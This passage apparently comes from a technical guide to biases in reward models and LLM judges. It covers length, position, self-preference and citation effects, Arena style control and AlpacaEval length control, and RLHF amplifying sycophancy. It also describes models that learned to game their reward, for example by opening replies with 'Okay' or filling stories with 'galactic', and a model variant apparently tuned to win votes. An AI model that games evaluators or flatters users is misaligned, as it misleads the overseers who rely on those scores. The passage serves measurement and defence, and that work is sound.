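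They also found two less familiar weaknesses. The models' scores depended on the order of the answers and on how closely an answer resembled the writing style of particular language models. The second weakness is a problem when comparing systems because a system's style runs through nearly all its answers, so testing more prompts will not average out the advantage.

Some of these biases can be reduced fairly simply. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) over answers with a feature, such as length, and over answers without it. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly represents the feature. They then removed each answer's component along that direction before the model calculated its score. This reduced the biases from length, uncertainty and order with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

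Sycophancy and model style resisted the same treatment. For sycophancy, this is probably because agreeing is a fault only when the user is wrong, so a reward model that ignored agreement altogether would lose information that is useful when the user is right. These biases deserve extra attention on the list, because a simple correction for a single feature may leave most of the problem in place.

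### LLM judges

*PRIMEAPE* tested twelve LLM judges on comparisons that people also judged. The LLM judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, only 4.7 points more often than people did. Their preference for longer answers is therefore mostly one that people share, or one that reflects real differences in quality.

The order of the answers had a clearer effect. When the researchers swapped the two answers, judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons. In both orders, they chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Developers can stop this from favouring either system by showing every pair in both orders. Votes based on position will still push the win rate towards 50%, so the rated gain may look smaller than it should.

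Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges favoured related models by 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve pairings. The largest figure was for GPT-5 judging answers from a much older GPT-4 model. If a company grades its new assistant with a judge from the same family, the score may reflect the assistant's resemblance to the judge as well as its quality.

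Judges can also differ sharply from each other. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared answers with the same content, one of which displayed what looked like a citation. On questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, it chose that answer 85.8% of the time. Claude chose it 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek 47.2%, both close to the 50% expected from a judge with no preference. Extra length did not explain the effect, since showing only the source was among the most effective versions. A developer who uses GPT-5.5 as a judge should put citations near the top of the list of weaknesses to test, but would leave them off if they relied on Claude's figure.

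Relying on old figures is just as risky. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% had expired and another 34% had weakened, including judges' preference for longer answers. Only three had grown stronger, including judges' preference for their own answers and models' tendency to praise things more when the user likes them.

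Not every form of sycophancy is growing. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, and newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. A list should have separate entries for giving way under pressure, agreeing with a false belief and praising the user's work, because an evaluator might punish one and reward another. The verdicts come from trends across many models, so an expired weakness can still be strong in a particular model.

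### Which weaknesses training will amplify

A weakness in the evaluator does no harm until answers exploit it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training makes a behaviour, such as exploiting a weakness, more common if it is over-represented among the high-reward answers that the starting model already gives.

To put this in symbols, take one prompt and let g(y) be 1 if answer y shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Let r(y) be the reward. Let k be the strength of optimisation, equal to 1/β in the RLHF formula, so that a lower price for moving away from the starting model means a larger k. The policy that maximises the formula takes each answer's starting probability and multiplies it by e^(k·r(y)). It then divides by Z, the average of e^(k·r) over the starting model's answers, to make the probabilities add up to 1. The covariance theorem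 states that

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. The proof is short. The average of g after training equals the starting average of g × e^(k·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g leaves the covariance over Z.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

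p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of starting answers with the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) among answers with and without it. Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, and the reward model gives 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. With k = 1, training has this effect:

| Answer | Share before | Reward | e^reward | Share × e^reward | Share after |
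|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 20% | 1 | 2.72 | 0.54 | 40% |
| Corrects the user | 80% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 60% |

The column of products sums to Z = 1.34, and 0.54/1.34 is 40%. The formula gives the same increase, 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34 = 0.20. With k = 2, agreement would reach 65%.

If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, best-of-n sampling with n = 4 would raise agreement from 20% to 59%. A correction could win only if all four answers were corrections, which happens 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

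When optimisation is weak, the average rewards of the two types of answer are enough to predict the direction of change. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose instead that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten scores 4. Agreement now has the lower average reward, 0.4. Training with k = 0.25 reduces agreement from 20% to 19%, but training with k = 1 raises it to 37%, because the few agreeing answers that score 4 get much more weight. A developer who compared only the averages would have wrongly expected the stronger training to reduce sycophancy.

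How common the behaviour is at the start also matters. If the starting model agreed with the false belief in 0.1% of its answers, the rewards in the table would raise that to 0.27% at k = 1 and 13% at k = 5. A low starting rate is therefore good protection only against moderate optimisation.

Developers can apply the theorem before training. They sample many answers to each prompt from the starting model, score them with the reward model, label the behaviour of interest and compare the scores of answers with and without it. The formula describes an ideal optimum that real training only approaches, so the predicted direction of change is more reliable than the predicted size. Shapira and colleagues found that the gap in scores predicted the direction across several models and datasets. The predicted change is relative to the starting model, which may not be the old system that users are comparing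 with the new one.

### Looking for weaknesses nobody has listed

The theorem also suggests looking for new weaknesses in what high-scoring answers have in common. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this search. Every five training steps, they gave a language model two answers from the latest batch to each of 16 prompts. They told it whether each answer had scored above or below the average for its prompt, and asked it to describe undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. They accepted a habit only if the language model found evidence of it in answers to at least two prompts, and they penalised accepted habits during training.

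For an assistant that acts as a counsellor, the search found 20 habits. To see whether they would have spread anyway, the researchers trained a second copy on the reward model alone. After training, over 90% of its replies showed at least one of the habits, and about 60% began with "Okay", which it had rarely done before. The counsellor's score on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, even though its reward kept rising. When the researchers trained a story-writing model the same way, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

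Someone checking replies one at a time could easily miss this, because one reply that begins with "Okay" or one story set in space is fine on its own. The pattern appears only across many answers to different prompts, so reviewers should read answers in batches and count repeated openings, words and themes. The search may also miss some habits because it relies on a language model to identify undesirable ones, and that model may share the evaluator's biases.

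Cases where people and an LLM judge disagree can also reveal an evaluator's weaknesses. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, who collected 1,830 cases in which a model's judgement went against a unanimous human one. They identified five features from these cases, then measured how often judges reversed their choice after a rewrite introduced one of them. Comprehensive lists caused reversals in 28.6% of cases on average, a focus on implementation in 19.6%, professional tone in 15.4%, jargon in 8.3% and narrative structure in 7.9%. Most published lists of evaluator weaknesses do not include a focus on implementation. But such disagreements cannot reveal a weakness that people and the judge share, since the two would agree.

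Finding weaknesses that users and the judge share requires comparing their ratings with a better-informed reference. Hosking and colleagues used their own careful checks, and a developer can have specialists review answers that both users and the judge approved. Vague impressions are also worth following up, such as the unease OpenAI's expert testers felt before the GPT-4o update.

Judges' written reasons can also suggest weaknesses to look for. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) argues for treating these explanations as data, whereas most earlier work scored answers on features chosen in advance. In the citation experiment, judges that picked the answer with a citation nearly always mentioned sources, and often called the answer better supported or easier to verify. This suggests a feature to test, although a judge's explanation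 may not describe what caused its choice.

However developers find a candidate weakness, they should test it on answers they didn't use to find it. If they try 200 features unrelated to the ratings and accept any that pass a 5% significance test, about ten will pass by luck. New pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature give a much better check. They also help identify features that merely accompany good answers, such as worked examples that appear mostly in correct solutions.

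The order in which to address the confirmed weaknesses depends on how the two systems differ. Suppose a new assistant leads its predecessor by 12 points. Headings raise an answer's chance of winning by 8 points when only one of the two answers has them, and the share of answers with headings has risen from 30% to 80%. If the effect is the same for all answers, headings account for about 8 × 0.5 = 4 points of the lead. Flattery has a larger effect, 25 points, but the share of flattering answers has risen only from 2% to 4%, so it accounts for half a point and the developer should deal with headings first.

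## Adjusting ratings for length and style

The headings calculation started from a known effect of 8 points. A developer can estimate such effects from votes already collected, usually with a regression that predicts each vote from which two systems competed and how much their answers differed in length or formatting. Setting those differences to zero in the regression estimates how the vote would have gone if the answers had matched on those features, which is roughly the controlled direct effect described earlier.

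Nobody varied length on purpose in these votes, though. Long answers also tend to differ from short ones in other ways, and these differences cause most of the method's errors.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

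Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The terms in the brackets are:

- θ, the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- φ × tanh(d/s), the effect of length. Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly the judge's choice follows length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three counts as 0.995.
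- ψ × γ, the effect of the instruction. The baseline finds some instructions harder than others (γ), and models differ in how much they benefit (ψ). This term makes the other estimates more precise.

γ is estimated once, from all the models on the leaderboard together, and the other parameters are fitted separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the published scores.

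They then delete the length term and average the remaining predictions over the 805 instructions. Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The full formula gives logistic(0.2 + 0.61), a 69% chance of winning. Without the length term, it gives logistic(0.2), or 55%.

To find out how easily a developer could manipulate the raw score, the researchers told several models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary. These are some of the resulting win rates, in per cent:

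| Win rate and prompt | GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, concise | 22.9 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Raw, standard | 50.0 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Raw, verbose | 64.3 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Adjusted, concise | 41.9 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 18.2 |
| Adjusted, standard | 50.0 | 23.7 | 30.2 | 25.3 |
| Adjusted, verbose | 51.6 | 23.2 | 33.8 | 30.3 |

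Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. After adjustment, only 1.6 points of that 14.3-point gain remained. For Mixtral, the differences almost disappeared.

The adjustment had much less effect on Claude 2.1, whose verbose answers still scored 12 points higher than its concise ones, compared with 15 before. Switching from the concise prompt to the verbose one roughly doubled its odds of winning, whereas it had tripled them before the adjustment. The concise prompt may have led Claude to leave out useful content, or the length term may have missed part of the judge's preference for long answers. The win rates are consistent with either explanation, because the prompts changed the content of the models' answers as well as their length.

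Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena did not correct its votes for style at the time, so the higher correlation means the adjusted judge ranks models more like people do, including where people reward the wrong things.

The models that gained most tended to write short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose by 20 places. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

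Developers could exploit this kind of correction by cutting an answer down to a few words whenever the model was going to lose anyway. The losses would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length, and after the length term was removed they would no longer count against the model. To discourage this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes losses to the model's weakness first and to length only afterwards.

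### Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena has the same problem with human voters. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For a comparison between systems A and B with scores a and b, the formula becomes

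P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄),

where each z is the difference between the answers in one feature and each g is a coefficient. The fit chooses the scores and coefficients together.

LMSYS calculates each difference as (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount), then normalises it so that the coefficients can be compared. It divides by the sum because 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable in a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one. Before normalisation, the first difference is about 0.02 and the second is 0.33.

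Several small models fell sharply, including GPT-4o-mini, from joint 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini, from joint 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In a separate ranking using only hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from joint 2nd to joint 1st.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emoji and the tone of the replies. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the tone of each chatbot's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive, while ignoring what the user had written. The table compares their coefficients with the earlier ones from LMSYS:

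| Feature | 2024: formatting only | 2024: formatting and length | 2025: with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | not included | not included | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | not included | not included | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | not included | not included | 0.0146 |
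| Neutral tone | not included | not included | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | not included | not included | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | not included | not included | −0.0034 |

Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested. Emoji had almost no effect after controlling for the other features. With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

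Tone looks much more important in simple win rates than in the regression. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but they may also have been longer or come from stronger models, and the regression adjusts for both. Oddly, very negative replies beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that some users had asked for insults, such as by writing "Roast me".

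### Turning a coefficient into votes

A coefficient adds to the score gap, so its effect in percentage points depends on where the comparison starts. Suppose two systems are equally good and one writes answers that are one unit longer on the normalised scale. (If the normalisation is the usual one, a unit is one standard deviation.) With Arena's coefficient of 0.2381, the longer answers should win

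logistic(0.2381) = 55.9%

of the votes. Two units would give 61.7%. A system that would otherwise win 80% of the time gains less from one unit, rising to 83.5%. A one-unit difference in very positive tone, with its coefficient of 0.0285, moves an even contest only to 50.7%.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer whose new model won 62% of its comparisons, a score gap of 0.49. If the model's answers were typically one unit longer than its predecessor's, and the developer's raters liked length as much as Arena's voters do, removing the length effect would leave a gap of 0.25, or a win rate of 56%. Length would then account for about half of the 12-point lead. Estimating the coefficient from the developer's own votes would be better, since its raters may care more or less about length than Arena's voters do, or even dislike it. LMArena, the company that grew out of the Arena project,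 has released its ranking code as an open-source Python package that includes an example of style-controlled ranking.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a different, experimental version with almost the same name reached second place on Arena. LMArena said that Meta had customised this version to do well on human preferences and had not made that clear enough (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, said it would add the downloadable version, and tightened its rules.

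The released version came 32nd, according to the software engineer Goedecke, who thought the experimental version had been tuned to write very long answers full of emoji. Chen and colleagues' coefficients suggest that the length helped much more than the emoji.

Some of the 30-place drop between the two versions of the model may reflect a difference in competence rather than exploitation, because tuning a model for human preference can change the content of its answers as well as their style. Rank is also a poor measure of the difference, because where many models have similar scores, a modest loss of votes can move a model down many places.

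Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants a public score before general release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the score if the released model differs. Companies may still test several unreleased variants anonymously, and Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release. Those votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the company picked the variant whose style voters liked best, since the new voters will probably like it too.

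### Arena's current rankings

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard began using the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, by default because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. This implies that the controlled version was the default elsewhere, and shows that a style coefficient estimated on one kind of task may not suit another.

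In May 2026, Arena began adjusting four of its rankings for two biases unrelated to style. It had started turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and it found both biases in the resulting votes. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates a coefficient for each bias so that neither counts towards a model's score.

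### Loading time and the choice of controls

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Users occasionally compare two answers during an ordinary conversation. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time.

Scale AI controls for length, amount of formatting and loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people unconsciously take the wait as a sign of careful thought, in which case the control removes a bias. But models that reason before they answer are slower, and Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. If the slower answers were better, the control also removes some of the credit for competence.

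The choice of controls can move a model several places in a ranking based on the same votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model that writes long answers, ranked 5th with no controls. It rose to 3rd when Scale AI controlled only for loading time and fell to 10th when it controlled only for length. With all three controls, it ranked 8th. A developer could try each version and report the most flattering one, so evaluators should choose the controls before anyone looks at the results.

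Formatting can also reflect a technical accident. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently produce Markdown, the markup that the chat window displays as headings and lists. Controlling for formatting alone lifted o3 from 9th to 5th. That adjustment is right for measuring how well o3 reasons, but users of that chat window did receive less readable answers.

### Word count in a field experiment

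The same kind of regression works on scores as well as votes. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The study compares ways of working with the same AI assistant, Microsoft Copilot, instead of comparing AI systems, but the split is calculated the same way.

In one task, pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 22. Pairs who followed the call-and-transcript protocol scored 4.96 points lower on average, and their plans were shorter (454 words against 740).

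When the regression included word count, the difference shrank to 3.34 points. The other 1.61 points, allowing for rounding, are the part explained by length. Spread over the difference of 286 words, that is a little over half a point per hundred words.

In a second task, employees worked alone after either standard Copilot training or training that presented the AI as a "thought partner". The results of the two splits were:

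| | Protocol for pairs | Thought-partner training |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect on the score | −4.96 | +0.77 |
| Part through word count | −1.61 | +0.56 |
| Part not through word count | −3.34 | +0.21 |
| Share through word count | 32.6% | 72.9% |

The 72.9% is much less informative than the 32.6% because it is a share of a total training effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When a total is near zero, small changes in it can change the percentage a lot. If the total had been +0.30 and the part that came through word count had stayed at +0.56, the share would have been 187%. The 32.6% is a share of a clear effect, though its 95% confidence interval still runs from 17.7% to 52.8%.

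Neither percentage measures the grader's length bias. The split assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both a document's length and its quality, and Farach and colleagues warn that this assumption is strong and may not hold. There is good reason to doubt it here, because 23 of the 62 pairs whose use of the protocol could be classified never managed to meet online. A pair who lost ten minutes of a half-hour task to a failed call would probably write a shorter and worse plan, and the regression would attribute part of that loss of quality to word count.

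The grading scheme also rewarded content that makes a plan longer. It awarded up to two points for each of three opportunities, with half a point each for a clear description, a named system or person, a detailed impact and an assessment of feasibility.

The researchers also asked how strong unmeasured influences would have to be to account for all of the remaining 3.34 points. Under a common assumption about how much of the variation in scores a complete model could explain, these influences would have to be 3.67 times as important as word count. If a complete model could explain all the variation, they would have to be only 0.65 times as important. The same check would help in comparisons between AI systems, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on unmeasured features.

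Human raters also graded some of the documents. GPT-4o-mini's scores were 4.9 points higher than theirs on average, but this gap did not differ significantly between the groups. If a length bias peculiar to GPT-4o-mini had produced the whole 1.61 points, the gap should have been larger for the group with longer plans. But only 61 documents had complete human ratings, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of that size.

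### When length carries quality

The earlier drug-warning example, with invented win rates, shows how badly the adjustment can go wrong. A new medical assistant gives the same answers as its predecessor to half of all questions and wins 50% of those comparisons. In the other half, it adds a necessary warning about drug interactions, which makes its answers 60 words longer. Raters recognise the value of the warning, so these answers win 80% of the time. The overall win rate is 65%.

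In these votes, the new assistant wins more often only when its answer is longer. The regression therefore puts the whole advantage into the length coefficient and predicts a 50% win rate at equal length, which erases all 15 points of real improvement. More votes would not help, because the regression already fits the data perfectly.

LMSYS similarly notes that working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. It therefore calls its analysis observational, and in 2024 it hoped to follow up with randomised trials.

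*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) explains why longer answers win by dividing the quality a judge perceives into two parts. One is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. The other is *desirability*, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. The study tested how each part affects judged quality by varying the prompt. One prompt asked for trivial details and tangents, while another asked the model to stay on the user's question and explore only what strengthened the main point.

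Both prompts can produce a long answer, but a word count doesn't distinguish anecdotes from relevant evidence. A developer could improve the regression by having specialists mark the passages a user needs and adjusting only for the number of words outside them. This costs more than counting tokens, but it would avoid penalizing the warning in the medical example.

Work on reward models raises the same question about what an adjustment removes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model whose scores were as unrelated to length as possible. The model became less accurate at predicting human choices when people had preferred the longer answer, more accurate when they had preferred the shorter one, and slightly less accurate overall.

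Zhao and colleagues reply that the drop in accuracy is not a loss of judgement. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a model could be right 58% of the time just by counting words. They are partly right, since some of the lost accuracy surely came from that shortcut. But people sometimes choose the longer answer because it is better, and agreement with human choices cannot show how many of the pairs the model now gets wrong were of that kind.

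They also found that scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly among the longest. AlpacaEval's tanh function and Arena's division by the sum both allow for some levelling off. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, so 200 extra tokens count the same in a brief reply as in an essay. If the real effect levels off, a linear correction like this will adjust too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

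### What stays in the competence estimate

The regression can also miss exploitation, because it corrects only for the features it includes. If the new medical assistant complimented the user in every answer instead of adding warnings, kept its answers the same length, and won 65% of comparisons because of the compliments, the adjusted win rate would still be 65%.

Adding a feature for flattery would not solve the problem if every answer from the new system contained flattery and no answer from the old one did, because the regression would fit the votes equally well whether flattery or the new system's strength explained them. Length can cause the same problem. If the new system always wrote exactly twice as many tokens as the old one, LMSYS's length difference would be one third on every prompt, and no number of votes on those two systems could separate the effect of length from the effect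 of competence.

Real systems vary more than this, but their features still tend to occur together. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th when LMSYS controlled for either length or formatting alone, and to 18th when it controlled for both. The two adjustments evidently removed much of the same advantage.

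As a rough guide, if two features have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty in each coefficient is about three times what it would be if they were unrelated. A leaderboard with many models makes their effects easier to separate, because some models will write long answers without lists and others will write short answers with many lists. A developer comparing two or three versions of one assistant rarely has that variety. It can use coefficients from a leaderboard, but it must then assume that its own users have the same tastes as the leaderboard's raters.

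### Leaderboards and developers

Removing the whole length effect suits a leaderboard, where developers could otherwise raise their scores by adding one sentence to the prompt asking for longer answers. The adjustment may underrate a few models whose answers are long because they are thorough, but it ensures that this trick raises scores much less.

Adjusting ratings for length and style penalises thorough answers, which may be the improvement that users wanted. A developer splitting a rated gain into capability and exploitation should therefore describe the part that disappears after the adjustment as the gain associated with length or style. The developer should treat it as an estimate of exploitation only after someone has read a sample of the longer answers and found that the extra material was padding.

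Comparisons in which the two answers were nearly the same length can also be analyzed separately. This requires no formula, so a large disagreement with the regression suggests that the regression's curve is wrong or that length matters more for some kinds of question. It does not prevent the error in the medical example, because the answers of equal length there are the ones without a warning, and on those questions the new assistant is no better than the old one.

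## Rewriting answers so that only the style changes

An experimenter can change an answer's length or layout, keep its content, and have the same evaluator rate both versions. Any difference between the ratings is then the effect of the change, whereas a regression has to work with answers that differ in many ways at once. In the medical example, an editor could shorten the new assistant's longer answers by tightening the prose around the drug warning. If the shortened answers still won about 80% of their comparisons, raters must have been rewarding the warning rather than the extra words.

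Editing thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so researchers usually have a language model do it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60. But a model told to change one thing often changes others too, such as spelling or layout.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures how strongly a reward model responds to one feature of an answer. Let y(1) be an answer with the feature and y(0) the same answer without it. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect,

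E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))],

where R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt and E is the average over prompts and answers. A naive estimate compares the average score of answers that happen to have the feature with the average score of those that don't. It therefore includes the effect of everything else that distinguishes the two groups.

Rewriting each answer avoids that problem but creates another, because the rewriter can change more than it was asked to. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They scrambled the spelling of reviews that did and left the others unchanged. One scrambled review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also corrected the spelling without being asked. The score rose to −5.6, so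 comparing the two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

RATE adds a second rewrite. GPT-4o changed the opening of its own corrected version back to "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing their scores gives the right answer, zero.

In symbols, let Re(y, w) be the model's rewrite of answer y with the feature switched on (w = 1) or off (w = 0). RATE calculates

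- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) for an answer that originally has the feature, and
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for an answer that originally lacks it,

and averages the results. The original's own score appears in neither line.

Here is an invented example. A reward model adds 0.5 for headings and 1.0 for the polish that the editing model gives to anything it touches. Two answers with equally good content would score as follows:

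| | Answer with headings | Answer without headings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| First rewrite | 4.0 (headings removed) | 4.5 (headings added) |
| Second rewrite | 4.5 (headings restored) | 4.0 (headings removed again) |
| Effect of headings from one rewrite | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Effect of headings from RATE | +0.5 | +0.5 |

With one rewrite, headings look harmful in the first column and three times as valuable as they really are in the second. The two errors cancel only if half of the original answers have headings. If 80% do, the average is −0.1, even though the true effect is positive.

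### What the second rewrite assumes

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting follow the same distribution in both directions, so the editing model is as likely to fix spelling when it adds headings as when it removes them. Second, the score is a sum, R = A + B, where A depends on the feature and on whatever rewriting leaves unchanged, and B depends on the side effects. The average of B is then the same for both rewrites and cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

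The assumption about direction is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts and examples when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. In the invented case, suppose the model adds a worked example worth 0.3 whenever it adds headings, and removes the example whenever it removes the headings. RATE's estimate of the headings' effect is then 0.8 instead of 0.5, because it includes the value of the example.

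The sum is wrong if headings raise the reward model's score more in well-written answers. RATE would then measure how much headings add to the score in the editing model's polished prose, which may differ from how much they add in a system's own rougher answers.

Some answers stop making sense when a given feature is changed. When Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite asked whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to prevent such results by first checking whether a feature applies to an answer, then pointing the editing model to the relevant passages.

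A second rewrite also increases the risk that the editing model drops something. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make a complicated edit to a document and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into categories and merging it again. After one round trip, GPT-4o's documents were 45.6% similar to the originals, compared with 96.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Short answers should lose less, because those documents were thousands of tokens long and the edits were much harder than adding headings. A developer can check by restyling some answers, reversing the change and looking for missing facts.

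### How far the estimates differ

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE stayed close to it. They then tested several leading reward models of the time, and the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that the supposed length bias of these models may come mainly from other differences between long and short answers.

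The paper's eight randomly chosen examples for length show the same pattern. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average, for answers that mostly score between 0.08 and 0.17. With RATE, the estimated advantage is 0.002. In one example, the score of a hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives rose from 0.134 to 0.174 when GPT-4o lengthened it. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.163, so most of the rise seems to come from something that both rewrites share, such as the tidier layout.

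But the shortened list still explained why a smaller drive is useful, which the original didn't. Asking for "longer" and then "shorter" doesn't necessarily return an answer to its starting length. If the two rewrites differ by only a few words, RATE will understate the effect of length. Reporting the effect per hundred words would help.

RATE describes an evaluator's tastes. To work out how much they contributed to a gain, a developer still has to multiply a feature's effect by the change in how often it appears, as in the earlier headings calculation. The result can also depend on whose answers the developer rewrites, because adding headings to the old system's answers and removing them from the new system's correspond to the two orders of the swap between systems.

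### The Evaluator Stress Test

The Evaluator Stress Test, by Akter and colleagues, is meant to warn developers during training that a model has begun to game its judge. It compares how far an answer's score falls when its format changes (Δfmt) with how far it falls when its content changes (Δcnt), averaging each fall over five variants of the answer. Format variants turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or change other markup, while keeping the number of tokens within 5% of the original. Content variants keep the format but paraphrase the answer or extract its key information. The test flags the answer if the ratio G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε) is above 0.6.

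Each variant must pass two automatic checks that its meaning is unchanged. One compares sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and requires a similarity above 0.85. The other uses a language model trained to recognise logical implication, which must give a probability above 0.7 that each version implies the other. Summaries must also keep most of the important names. About 94% of the format variants passed. People who checked a sample judged 87% equivalent in meaning.

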